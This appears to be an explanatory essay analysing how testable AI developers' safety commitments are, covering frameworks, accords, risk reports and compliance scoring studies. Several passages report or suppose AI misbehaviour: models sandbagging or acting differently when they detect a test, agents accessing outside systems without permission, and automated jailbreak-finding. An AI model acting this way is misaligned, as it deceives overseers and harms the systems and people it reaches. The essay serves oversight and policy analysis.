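Take a limit that requires a rate below 5%, and a model whose true rate is 8%. The model should fail. If the prompts are independent draws from the requests that the limit covers, the chance of seeing *k* or fewer unsafe answers in a test of *n* prompts follows the binomial formula:

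P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

Here *p* is the true rate, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* prompts out of *n*. In a test of 50 prompts, the model passes with two or fewer unsafe answers, because three would be 6%. The chance of that is

0.92⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.08 × 0.92⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.08² × 0.92⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0155 + 0.0672 + 0.1433 = 0.226.

The unsafe model passes about 23% of the time. In a test of 200 prompts, it passes only if it gives nine or fewer unsafe answers, which happens about 4% of the time. The larger test is also less likely to fail a model that is within the limit, such as one with a true rate of unsafe answers of 3%.

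| Test | Unsafe answers allowed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 8% passes | Chance that a model with a true rate of 3% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts | 2 | 23% | 81% |
| 200 prompts | 9 | 4% | 92% |

Repeated testing can undo the protection. If a company ran three separate 50-prompt tests on the 8% model and counted only the best result, the model would pass about 54% of the time. Using near-identical prompts causes a similar problem, because 200 of them may provide little more information than 50 different ones.

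A precise commitment should therefore state the number of prompts, how the company chose them, and what happens after a failed test. xAI's 2025 framework gave the limit but none of these details. An outsider who learned only that a model had passed could not tell whether the result was strong evidence or luck.

### Where the chain breaks

Sampling error is the easiest of these problems to fix, because a company can ask the model more questions. But more questions don't help if the test measures the wrong thing or the model performs below its real ability.

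Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out everything the model can do, is particularly dangerous because the score stays below the threshold, so the company adds no safeguards and has no obvious reason to test again. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, since somebody may later build better software around the same model and get more out of it. It also tailors its methods to the access that users will have. If the company plans to release a model's weights, its testers should try retraining the model, as an attacker could.

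Some models may recognise that they are being tested. xAI acknowledged in 2025 that a model might then change its behaviour, intentionally or not, and that realistic tests are hard to build. This can distort tests of safeguards as well as tests of capabilities. A model that refuses reliably only when a prompt looks like a test would score well on refusal benchmarks, and using 10,000 prompts would only measure the misleading behaviour more precisely. If OpenAI finds that a model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), its framework calls for a method that overcomes the problem or, failing that, a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do.

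Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Once the best models score close to the maximum, a test can't separate a model that is somewhat dangerous from one that is far more so. Scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, were already approaching the maximum when xAI drafted its limits. xAI suggested a limit of 65%, but GPT-4, released in 2023, had scored 82.2%. On the virology test, the suggested limit was 15%, while the best models had reached 35.4% and expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. Such low limits could work only if refusals counted towards the score. A company that wanted to measure underlying knowledge would have to raise the limit, find a harder test or rely on expert judgement.

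A measure can also be a poor proxy for the harm from the start. ailabwatch, a newsletter that republished the essay on xAI's framework, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". Lying under pressure is at least relevant to whether people can oversee a model. But passing MASK is very weak evidence of control, because it does not test whether a model would resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, and a limit of 1 in 2 would accept a model that lied 49% of the time.

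In other cases the proxy becomes a worse measure of the harm as technology changes. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers share a set of capability thresholds and require sufficient safeguards before anyone passes each one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much more capable without approaching a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from the company's internal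 code. These problems make it essential to combine perplexity with other evaluations, as OpenAI proposes to do.

Thresholds defined in words avoid some of these problems but create others. OpenAI's High level for biology refers to "meaningful" help for novices. The LessWrong essay on OpenAI's framework points out that it is unclear whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or all of them. The essay also observes that the High cyber level requires AI to automate hackers' work, though AI could give human hackers an enormous boost before then. Among the policies that METR compared, Google DeepMind's threshold similarly refers to expected harm at "severe scale", and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift". Two careful reviewers could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model had crossed either threshold.

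A numerical threshold can also use a measure other than a benchmark score. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a fivefold acceleration in research, such as a generation of model progress in four weeks. This is much closer to the feared event than a test score would be. But the acceleration must last several months to meet the threshold, so the company would already have been in danger for that long. OpenAI calls the acceleration a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent, which is harder to define.

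Even when a company measures a capability well, it may also fail to apply the right safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing, and tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for its Critical level and expected to update its framework before any model got there. In August 2026, when Astra might already have reached Critical for cybersecurity, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The halt is meant for this situation, but a company that has to design its safeguards during a halt will be under pressure to accept whatever it can build quickly.

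### When a company cannot rule out a threshold

The main response to these weaknesses is a precautionary rule, under which a company adds safeguards unless the evidence shows that a model is not dangerous. With an ordinary threshold, the company adds them only once the evidence shows that the model is dangerous. Poor tests therefore lead to more caution under the precautionary rule and less under the ordinary one.

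OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company applied this rule to Astra. Based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it tightened controls while it was still testing the model. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored all agentic use of the model for risky actions, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. The main text of the 2025 framework contains a milder provision, under which OpenAI starts work on safeguards, but need not have them in place, when a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

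The precautionary rule also triggers safeguards for models that are safe. Suppose the company must be 95% confident that a model's true rate of unsafe answers is below the 5% limit. A test of 50 prompts could never establish this, since a model exactly at the limit would give no unsafe answers about 8% of the time. With 200 prompts, the company could accept at most four unsafe answers, and a model with a true rate of 3% would pass only 28% of the time, compared with 92% under the ordinary rule. With 1,000 prompts, the company could accept up to 38 unsafe answers, and the same model would pass about 94% of the time. A company under a precautionary rule therefore has a strong reason to improve its measurements, because that is the only legitimate way to avoid unnecessary safeguards.

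Safeguards use a frontier developer's computing power and delay its releases. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2026 that its stronger requirements slow releases. Restricting a useful model that would have been safe also deprives customers and researchers of some of its benefits. These burdens are reasonable when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, but they give the company a reason to define "rule out" loosely.

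A rule that requires safeguards whenever a company cannot rule out a capability needs a standard of evidence. Nobody can rule out a capability completely, so the rule, read literally, would apply to every model and the thresholds would stop distinguishing between them. If the company decides case by case how much doubt is too much, the rule becomes as vague as the word "severe". A commitment could instead name the tests, confidence level and safety margin that the company requires before it treats a model as below the threshold.

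In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Developers would then have to justify continuing even if no test had found a warning sign. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

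OpenAI argued for shared thresholds partly on the grounds that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind less careful ones, People Matters reported. According to InfoCom, the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

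## How broad commitments cover many practices

Much safety work produces no test score, so a rule that ties safeguards to scores cannot cover it. Examples include noticing that a monitoring system has failed, reporting an incident on time, and making sure someone has enough authority to delay a launch. Comprehensive commitments try to cover this work too, but it is hard to do so without ending up with a list of good intentions. Developers and governments have tried four main instruments: a list of duties, layers of people who check one another's work, a regular written argument about risk, and a review at each stage of a model's development.

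### The duties in the EU Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains ten commitments, which apply to a signatory's most capable models. Some specify a document or a deadline, so a breach would be easy to recognise, while others depend on judgement.

| Commitment | What the company must do | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write a safety and security framework, follow it and keep it up to date | A missing framework, or a decision that ignored it |
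| 2. Risk identification | Assess four named risks (CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and look for others | Leaving out a named risk; a careless search for others is harder to prove |
| 3. Risk analysis | Test the model, work out how it could cause harm, estimate the risk and keep watching after release | Missing tests or estimates |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Set criteria in advance and proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Releasing a model that fails the company's own criteria |
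| 5. Safety mitigations | Apply appropriate safeguards throughout the model's life | Unclear, because "appropriate" needs interpretation |
| 6. Security mitigations | State which kinds of attacker the company aims to keep out, and protect the model against them | Missing protections; a theft by such an attacker would be strong evidence |
| 7. Model reports | Give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, and update it | A missing or outdated report |
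| 8. Responsibility | Assign responsibility for risk, provide resources and promote a healthy risk culture | Unassigned duties; a poor culture is harder to prove |
| 9. Serious incidents | Track serious incidents and report them by set deadlines | A late or missing report |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records for the AI Office and publish summaries where necessary | Missing records |

The first four commitments work as a cycle. Suppose a company is preparing a model that writes software. Its framework already defines risk tiers, and its tests put the model's cyber risk in a tier the company has called unacceptable. The company must then add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and assess the risk again. The other commitments support that decision by requiring the company to make somebody responsible for it, tell the AI Office about it, and report what goes wrong later.

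Incident reporting is the most exact of the ten commitments. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm, counted from when the company learns that its model may have been involved. Anyone who knows that date and the date of the report can check whether the report was late, but no comparable fact would prove that a company had failed to promote a healthy risk culture.

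A commitment may contain many duties but apply them to few models. In its public document on the EU and California rules, OpenAI applies its process for systemic risks to models deployed externally. The process covers internally deployed models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. A company could therefore carry out every duty for its public models and far fewer for a stronger model that only its staff use.

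### Layers of control in the White House Accord

The Code has legal powers behind it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026, creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The two-page accord relies on four layers of people and controls:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
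2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a model in a cybersecurity test finds an open connection to the internet and starts probing another company's server. The controls should block it or raise an alarm. If the alarm is broken, the internal team should have found the fault through routine checks. If that team missed it through carelessness or pressure, the outside auditor may still find it. Because the auditor also reports to the board committee, a manager who wants to launch on time cannot easily hide the finding. Anthropic has reported four real cases in which Claude models in test environments accessed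 outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own.

This arrangement protects better against controls that fail than against the absence of controls nobody thought to build, because the checking team and the auditor both ask whether the controls work, while the company largely decides what they are for. As reported, the accord sets no capability thresholds or test scores, and it doesn't specify any finding that would oblige a company to stop. The clause on hacking comes closest to a testable promise because it describes an outcome, so one confirmed break-in would be evidence that a company had fallen short.

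The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could eventually give auditors something firmer to apply.

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House's AI task force has since added dates to the accord. Companies should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by December 31, 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by January 31, 2027. The dates make the accord more precise, since a company either has an evaluator by the deadline or does not. But the safety teams and evaluators are due a month before the controls they will check. That order makes sense if the new teams help design the controls, but it is less useful if companies hire people to meet the first deadline and leave them with little to examine. LaCasse adds that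 nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed either date.

### Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer estimates how much risk its models pose and defends the estimate with evidence. Anthropic began requiring these reports in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped its earlier promise to pause. The company publishes one every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Each report must describe how models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and disclose noteworthy departures from the practices it described last time.

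Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether the assessment is adequate, then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers would create similar risks anyway.

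The evidence can include much more than capability tests. Anthropic's February 2026 report covered the company's monitoring of proposed changes to its software and of employees' use of its coding tool, Claude Code. In an April report on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and concluded that it needed to speed up its work on safeguards. Developers can use a written argument to give this kind of early warning even when a model has crossed no threshold.

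The August 2026 report is 186 pages long. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the report considers three threat models: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The report therefore examines a much broader range of practices than risks.

It claims that Anthropic's models have not reached the threshold for automated research. The policy sets two conditions, either of which would meet the threshold. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, with automation a plausible and substantial cause. Progress here means gains in what AI systems can do, and its speed is compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI. Suppose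 that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at the doubled rate would then bring a gain of about 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Three pieces of evidence bear on the claim:

- Use of the models: Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This shows heavy reliance on AI but satisfies neither condition, because people may still choose the problems, judge the results and catch the mistakes.
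- Speed of research: Anthropic believes AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This is the most relevant evidence. Anthropic points out in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress, so a smaller speed-up probably has not doubled it either. The company cannot observe how fast its staff would have worked without Claude, however, so it has to estimate.
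- Task-based tests: the best of these have saturated, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, so they can no longer show how far the models are from the threshold.

The claim may well be true, but it now depends heavily on Anthropic's judgement about its own productivity. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at "low" while expressing noticeably less confidence. In February, Anthropic (2026) had already acknowledged that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR, which reviewed that month's section on automated research, is one of the few outsiders to have seen some of the redacted material.

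Weak evidence has a different effect here than under OpenAI's precautionary rule for Astra. Anthropic treats the threshold as met only once it determines that one of the two conditions holds, so doubt alone does not trigger the consequences. One consequence is an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers a model meeting the threshold. Before that determination, Anthropic has to arrange an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, although scrutiny would be especially useful while the question is still open.

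The reports have still revealed information that a simple pass or fail would have hidden. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered some contractor conversations for eleven months. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was initially sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He added that this is reassuring only if the company is not leaving out the worst of it.

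### OpenAI's reviews from training to release

A company that reports every few months may start using a new model before its next report. The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 instead take place before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release.

The first review matters because a model can cause harm before any customer has access to it. A research model might run in a closed environment with a few specialists, whereas an internal model might have access to the company's code and work unattended for hours. Safeguards that were adequate in the closed environment may be useless once the model is used internally, and a developer that reviews models only before release would miss this change.

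The corresponding check for training would be the safety documentation, ideally a safety case, that OpenAI wants developers to produce before continuing a frontier run.

The company itself makes the decision at each point. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so a review lets safety staff object before each step but not veto it.

The schedule also gives little detail about what a reviewer has to find before a model must be delayed. If the framework already has a threshold for a risk, as it does for cybersecurity, the reviewer can apply it. For a risk without one, such as a model's tendency to exceed its permissions, two reviewers could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence without either breaking the rules.

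### Narrow targets inside a broad policy

A company can make a broad policy more testable by including narrow targets in it. Anthropic (2026) does this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company says these are public goals, not hard commitments, and that it will openly grade its progress toward them. It may change the goals, but promises to try not to weaken one simply because it cannot meet it.

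Safety projects often need work from several departments that have other priorities, and part of the purpose of a public date is to give them a reason to cooperate. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, calls this a "forcing function". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, so the main penalty is damage to its reputation.

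One goal concerned red-teaming. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks that get past its models' filters. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method by January 1, 2027 that could find jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all those outsiders combined. Anthropic would judge success through a report on whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders'.

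Anthropic completed the goal on October 6 and removed it from the roadmap on October 19, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). The company had built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from April 20 to September 11. The comparison covered 24 question-filter pairs, from eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human participants had weeks or months.

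This is strong evidence that the system can find serious jailbreaks quickly, but the comparison was narrower than the goal. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the bounties tested only the biological filters. Anthropic also compared its system with the best submission on each question, although the goal referred to what all participants could find together. Several weaker submissions might reveal more kinds of flaw than the best one. The 24 pairs reuse eight questions, so they are not 24 independent tests. Anthropic judged the result itself and announced it in a short update, with a longer post to follow.

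The target was still more useful than a promise to "improve red-teaming" would have been, because an outsider can compare the target with the result and see exactly where they differ. Removing the target did not end red-teaming, because Anthropic's main policy still commits the company to protections at least as robust as its existing ones, which include red-teaming.

A broader goal on the same roadmap was much harder to grade. Anthropic had promised to check its training data and models against Claude's Constitution, a public document describing the character and principles it wants its models to have. It had also promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that the models were aligned. Both were due by October 1. On October 19, the company reported that it had tested those arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped running one training-data check routinely because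 the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It then retired the goal and is considering which alignment goals would be more effective. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the shortfall, but nobody can say how large it was because the goal never defined "thoroughly".

### The Dumfries House Principles

The ten Dumfries House Principles are the least specific of the broad commitments and among the newest. King Charles III hosted AI executives at Buckingham Palace for the launch on December 4, 2026. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the principles came out of a September meeting in Scotland and confidential discussions run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. According to the launch statement, the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system.

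Accounts differ on whether AI companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. Royal sources told the news agency PA that the companies showed voluntary support by helping with the drafting and attending the reception. The principles have no enforcement or reporting requirement.

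One principle is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". Suppose tests show that a model lies to users 10% of the time under pressure. The principle sets no maximum rate and names no test, so the company could reply that it designed the model to be honest and is still improving it. The words "by design" make this defence easier because they shift the focus to the company's intent. Only extreme evidence, such as proof that the company deliberately trained the model to deceive users, would clearly show a breach. xAI's old limit on dishonesty was far too lenient, but an outsider could at least tell whether a model had exceeded it.

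A more substantial principle, as Freedom Bunker summarises it, is that only people may decide to kill or convict someone, or to refuse them care or freedom, and that a merely ceremonial approval does not count. A health insurer would clearly breach this if its software rejected treatment with no person involved. It would probably also breach it if an employee approved 500 rejections in a four-hour morning, at about 29 seconds each, but the principle sets no minimum review time. A testable version could require that the employee sees the evidence and can overturn the result, and that the insurer records how often employees do overturn results.

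It would still be unclear who had broken the promise, because the insurer makes the decision, while the companies that backed the principles mostly supply the model. A developer could take the principle seriously and forbid customers to automate such decisions, or it could argue that it is not responsible for its customers' conduct. Neither response would clearly contradict the text.

Supporters do not claim that the principles work as rules. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who welcomes the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by. That is a reasonable purpose for a statement of principles. But the text also calls on developers to address "potential existential risks", as WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*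 reported, and risks that serious require more than agreement on values. Part of what is missing is clear accountability. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, told IT-Online that engineers must make clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

### Discretion, paperwork and competing duties

Broad commitments tend to fail in similar ways, most obviously through wording that leaves the company free to do nothing. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page, for example, describes regular evaluations, threat modelling and red-teaming as techniques the company "may employ". Anthropic does use them, but that wording would let it drop any of them without breaking the commitment.

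A duty to make a good argument also leaves room for different practices. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems will not cause a catastrophe. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic also decides which arguments are good, and that a company can always convince itself if the matter is important enough to it. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment looks like, and thinks third parties should eventually judge the arguments. It keeps the wording flexible because it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model is dangerous.

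Companies can also put too much effort into documents. One of Anthropic's roadmap goals was to write an internal report on how long it should keep customers' data, which affects how well it can detect misuse. Anthropic finished the report three days before the deadline and later decided not to set a follow-up goal, though it says it has begun a major project on the subject. Meeting the goal showed that Anthropic had written the report, but outsiders cannot tell how much the report improved safety.

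In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported both a formal failure and a substantive one. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, which was easy to detect and probably did little harm. It had also left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, an omission that could have made a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged the risk from both lapses to be minimal. The second kind is still more worrying, and a reviewer who checked only dates and signatures would miss it. Anthropic's policy now requires an outside compliance review about once a year, but that review covers procedures, not whether the company's conclusions were right.

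A third problem is that a long list of duties rarely shows which should come first. A company cannot learn from the EU Code's ten commitments whether to spend its next month on better security or better evaluations. Anthropic faced this kind of choice in May 2026, when it delayed part of an experimental security project by four and a half months to focus on fixing many ordinary weaknesses. It argued that the fixes would do more for safety, which is plausible because attackers usually look for the weakest point. But the same freedom would let a less careful company finish its easy duties and postpone the important ones. A commitment could limit this by requiring the company to complete a few named duties before it moves a model to the next stage.

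Defenders of broad commitments reply that a fixed list will miss new risks. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents support this argument. OpenAI acknowledged after the Hugging Face incident that its Preparedness Framework was too narrow for the problem, and the White House Accord's clause on unintended access followed disclosures by three signatories. Negotiators can add a risk to a list once it has caused harm, but a duty to monitor everything a model does might help developers catch it earlier.

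This reply justifies broad coverage but not vague wording. The EU Code combines four named risks with a duty to search for others, and its incident deadlines apply whatever kind of risk caused the harm. Anthropic makes another attempt in its roadmap, with a goal it calls "eyes on everything". By January 1, 2027, the company aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Such records can be useful even if nobody predicts the next kind of misconduct. An auditor could choose a training run at random and ask to see its records, if Anthropic had first said which activities count as critical.

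## Checking commitments from public documents

Few outsiders can get a developer's training records, so most have to work from what the company publishes, such as policies, blog posts and model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities and the tests it went through). To compare companies, researchers break a promise into yes-or-no or graded questions, called scoring items, and look for published evidence that answers each one. The score depends heavily on how the researchers word the questions and how they score an item when they find no evidence.

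### Thirty questions about the White House pledge

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on the 2023 commitments. Fifteen of the companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items taken from the White House's wording, for a total of 480 judgements. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three items: whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

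A company earned a point for an item only if the researchers found one of its own public documents showing that it had done what the item described. They accepted evidence up to December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every item independently, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%, but two people answering at random, with the same overall share of yes answers, would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

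The average company scored 53% (52% in the abstract of the paper's conference version). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, by satisfying 25 of the 30 items, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of the high scores reflect only what companies were already doing when they signed.

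| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Eight companies made no audio or visual models but still received full marks |
| Publish what models can and cannot do | 64% | All sixteen reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research societal risks | 55% | The items are so broad that modest steps earned a point |
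| Share information about risks | 53% | Every company earned a point for belonging to the same government-run consortium |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
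| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, though some may protect their weights without saying so |

Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero on protecting model weights, but their detailed table gives it all three points. If the table is right, ten companies scored zero and the average would rise to 23%. Weight protection has the lowest average either way, but because one company can move an average by six percentage points, small differences between commitments mean little.

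The 92% for labelling AI-generated content also inflates the overall result. Without that commitment, the average across the remaining 26 items would be about 47%.

### Concrete and loose promises

Companies did not consistently score higher on concrete commitments than on loose ones, as would be expected if precise promises were easier to keep. They averaged 34% on reward programmes for people who report flaws, a very concrete commitment, and 55% on societal risks, where the items include "advance privacy" and "protect children". The low score for reward programmes probably reflects real gaps, since a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has good reason to advertise its programme. However, the eight companies that make audio or visual models averaged 84% on labelling AI-generated content, which is also a concrete commitment.

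The scoring method explains part of this, because a company can score well on a vague commitment by doing little. For the vaguest items, Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

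Commercial interest seems to explain what companies publish better than the precision of their commitments does. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, while only five published safety evaluations. Both are easy to check, but describing a model's abilities also helps to sell it.

Even if companies clearly kept concrete promises better than vague ones, that would not prove that precision makes companies comply. Negotiators may find it easier to agree on exact wording for things companies already do, in which case compliance would explain the precision. Wang and colleagues also had no scores from before the pledge or for companies that never signed. A fair test would give some companies an exact promise and similar companies a vague version of it, then compare their behaviour before and after. The White House pledge doesn't allow this comparison because all sixteen companies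 signed essentially the same text.

It is easier to settle whether a company kept its word when the commitment is precise, and the one on reward programmes was not. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledge, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, and that those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded important concerns such as jailbreaks. He considered this weak but conceded that such a programme "arguably complies", because the commitment is so vague. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of the same year, gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks. The companies may have improved their programmes in the meantime. But the commitment did not specify which flaws a programme had to cover, so the same programme could have earned both criticism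 and full marks.

### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, in their study for SaferAI, examined what companies had committed to do, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had acted. Stelling and colleagues read the twelve published frontier safety frameworks and scored each on 65 criteria. Each criterion has a checklist and is graded from 0% (the framework doesn't mention the practice) to 100% (the company could hardly do better). A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria carry different weights within four areas that count equally: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (the safeguards themselves), and governance.

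Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and no company reached 50% in any of the four areas.

Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and calculated that a company matching its best peer on every one would have scored 54%. For example, suppose one company scores 75% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 10% and 50%. Their averages are 42.5% and 30%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 62.5%.

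The median company could therefore triple its score by adopting practices that other companies already use. Governance has the most room for improvement, with a median score of 20% against 75% for the companies' best practices combined. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Other industries have long had risk executives and internal audits, so a developer can't blame immature science for lacking them.

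The 54% also shows how far the whole industry is from the standard, which Stelling and colleagues borrowed from older industries and call aspirational. An 18% score means that a company's framework contains little of what the researchers would expect in a mature one, not that the company controls 18% of its risk.

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest and publish a quotation and their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous. The scores also go out of date quickly. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten, and SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026.

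### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 items in six areas, including risk assessment, harms that have already happened, and protection for whistleblowers. It drew on company documents, journalism, outside benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each item. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

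| Company | Score | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

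The letter grades make some differences look larger than they are. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and its grade appears as a C+ in one place in the index's text. The scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud differ by 0.01 points.

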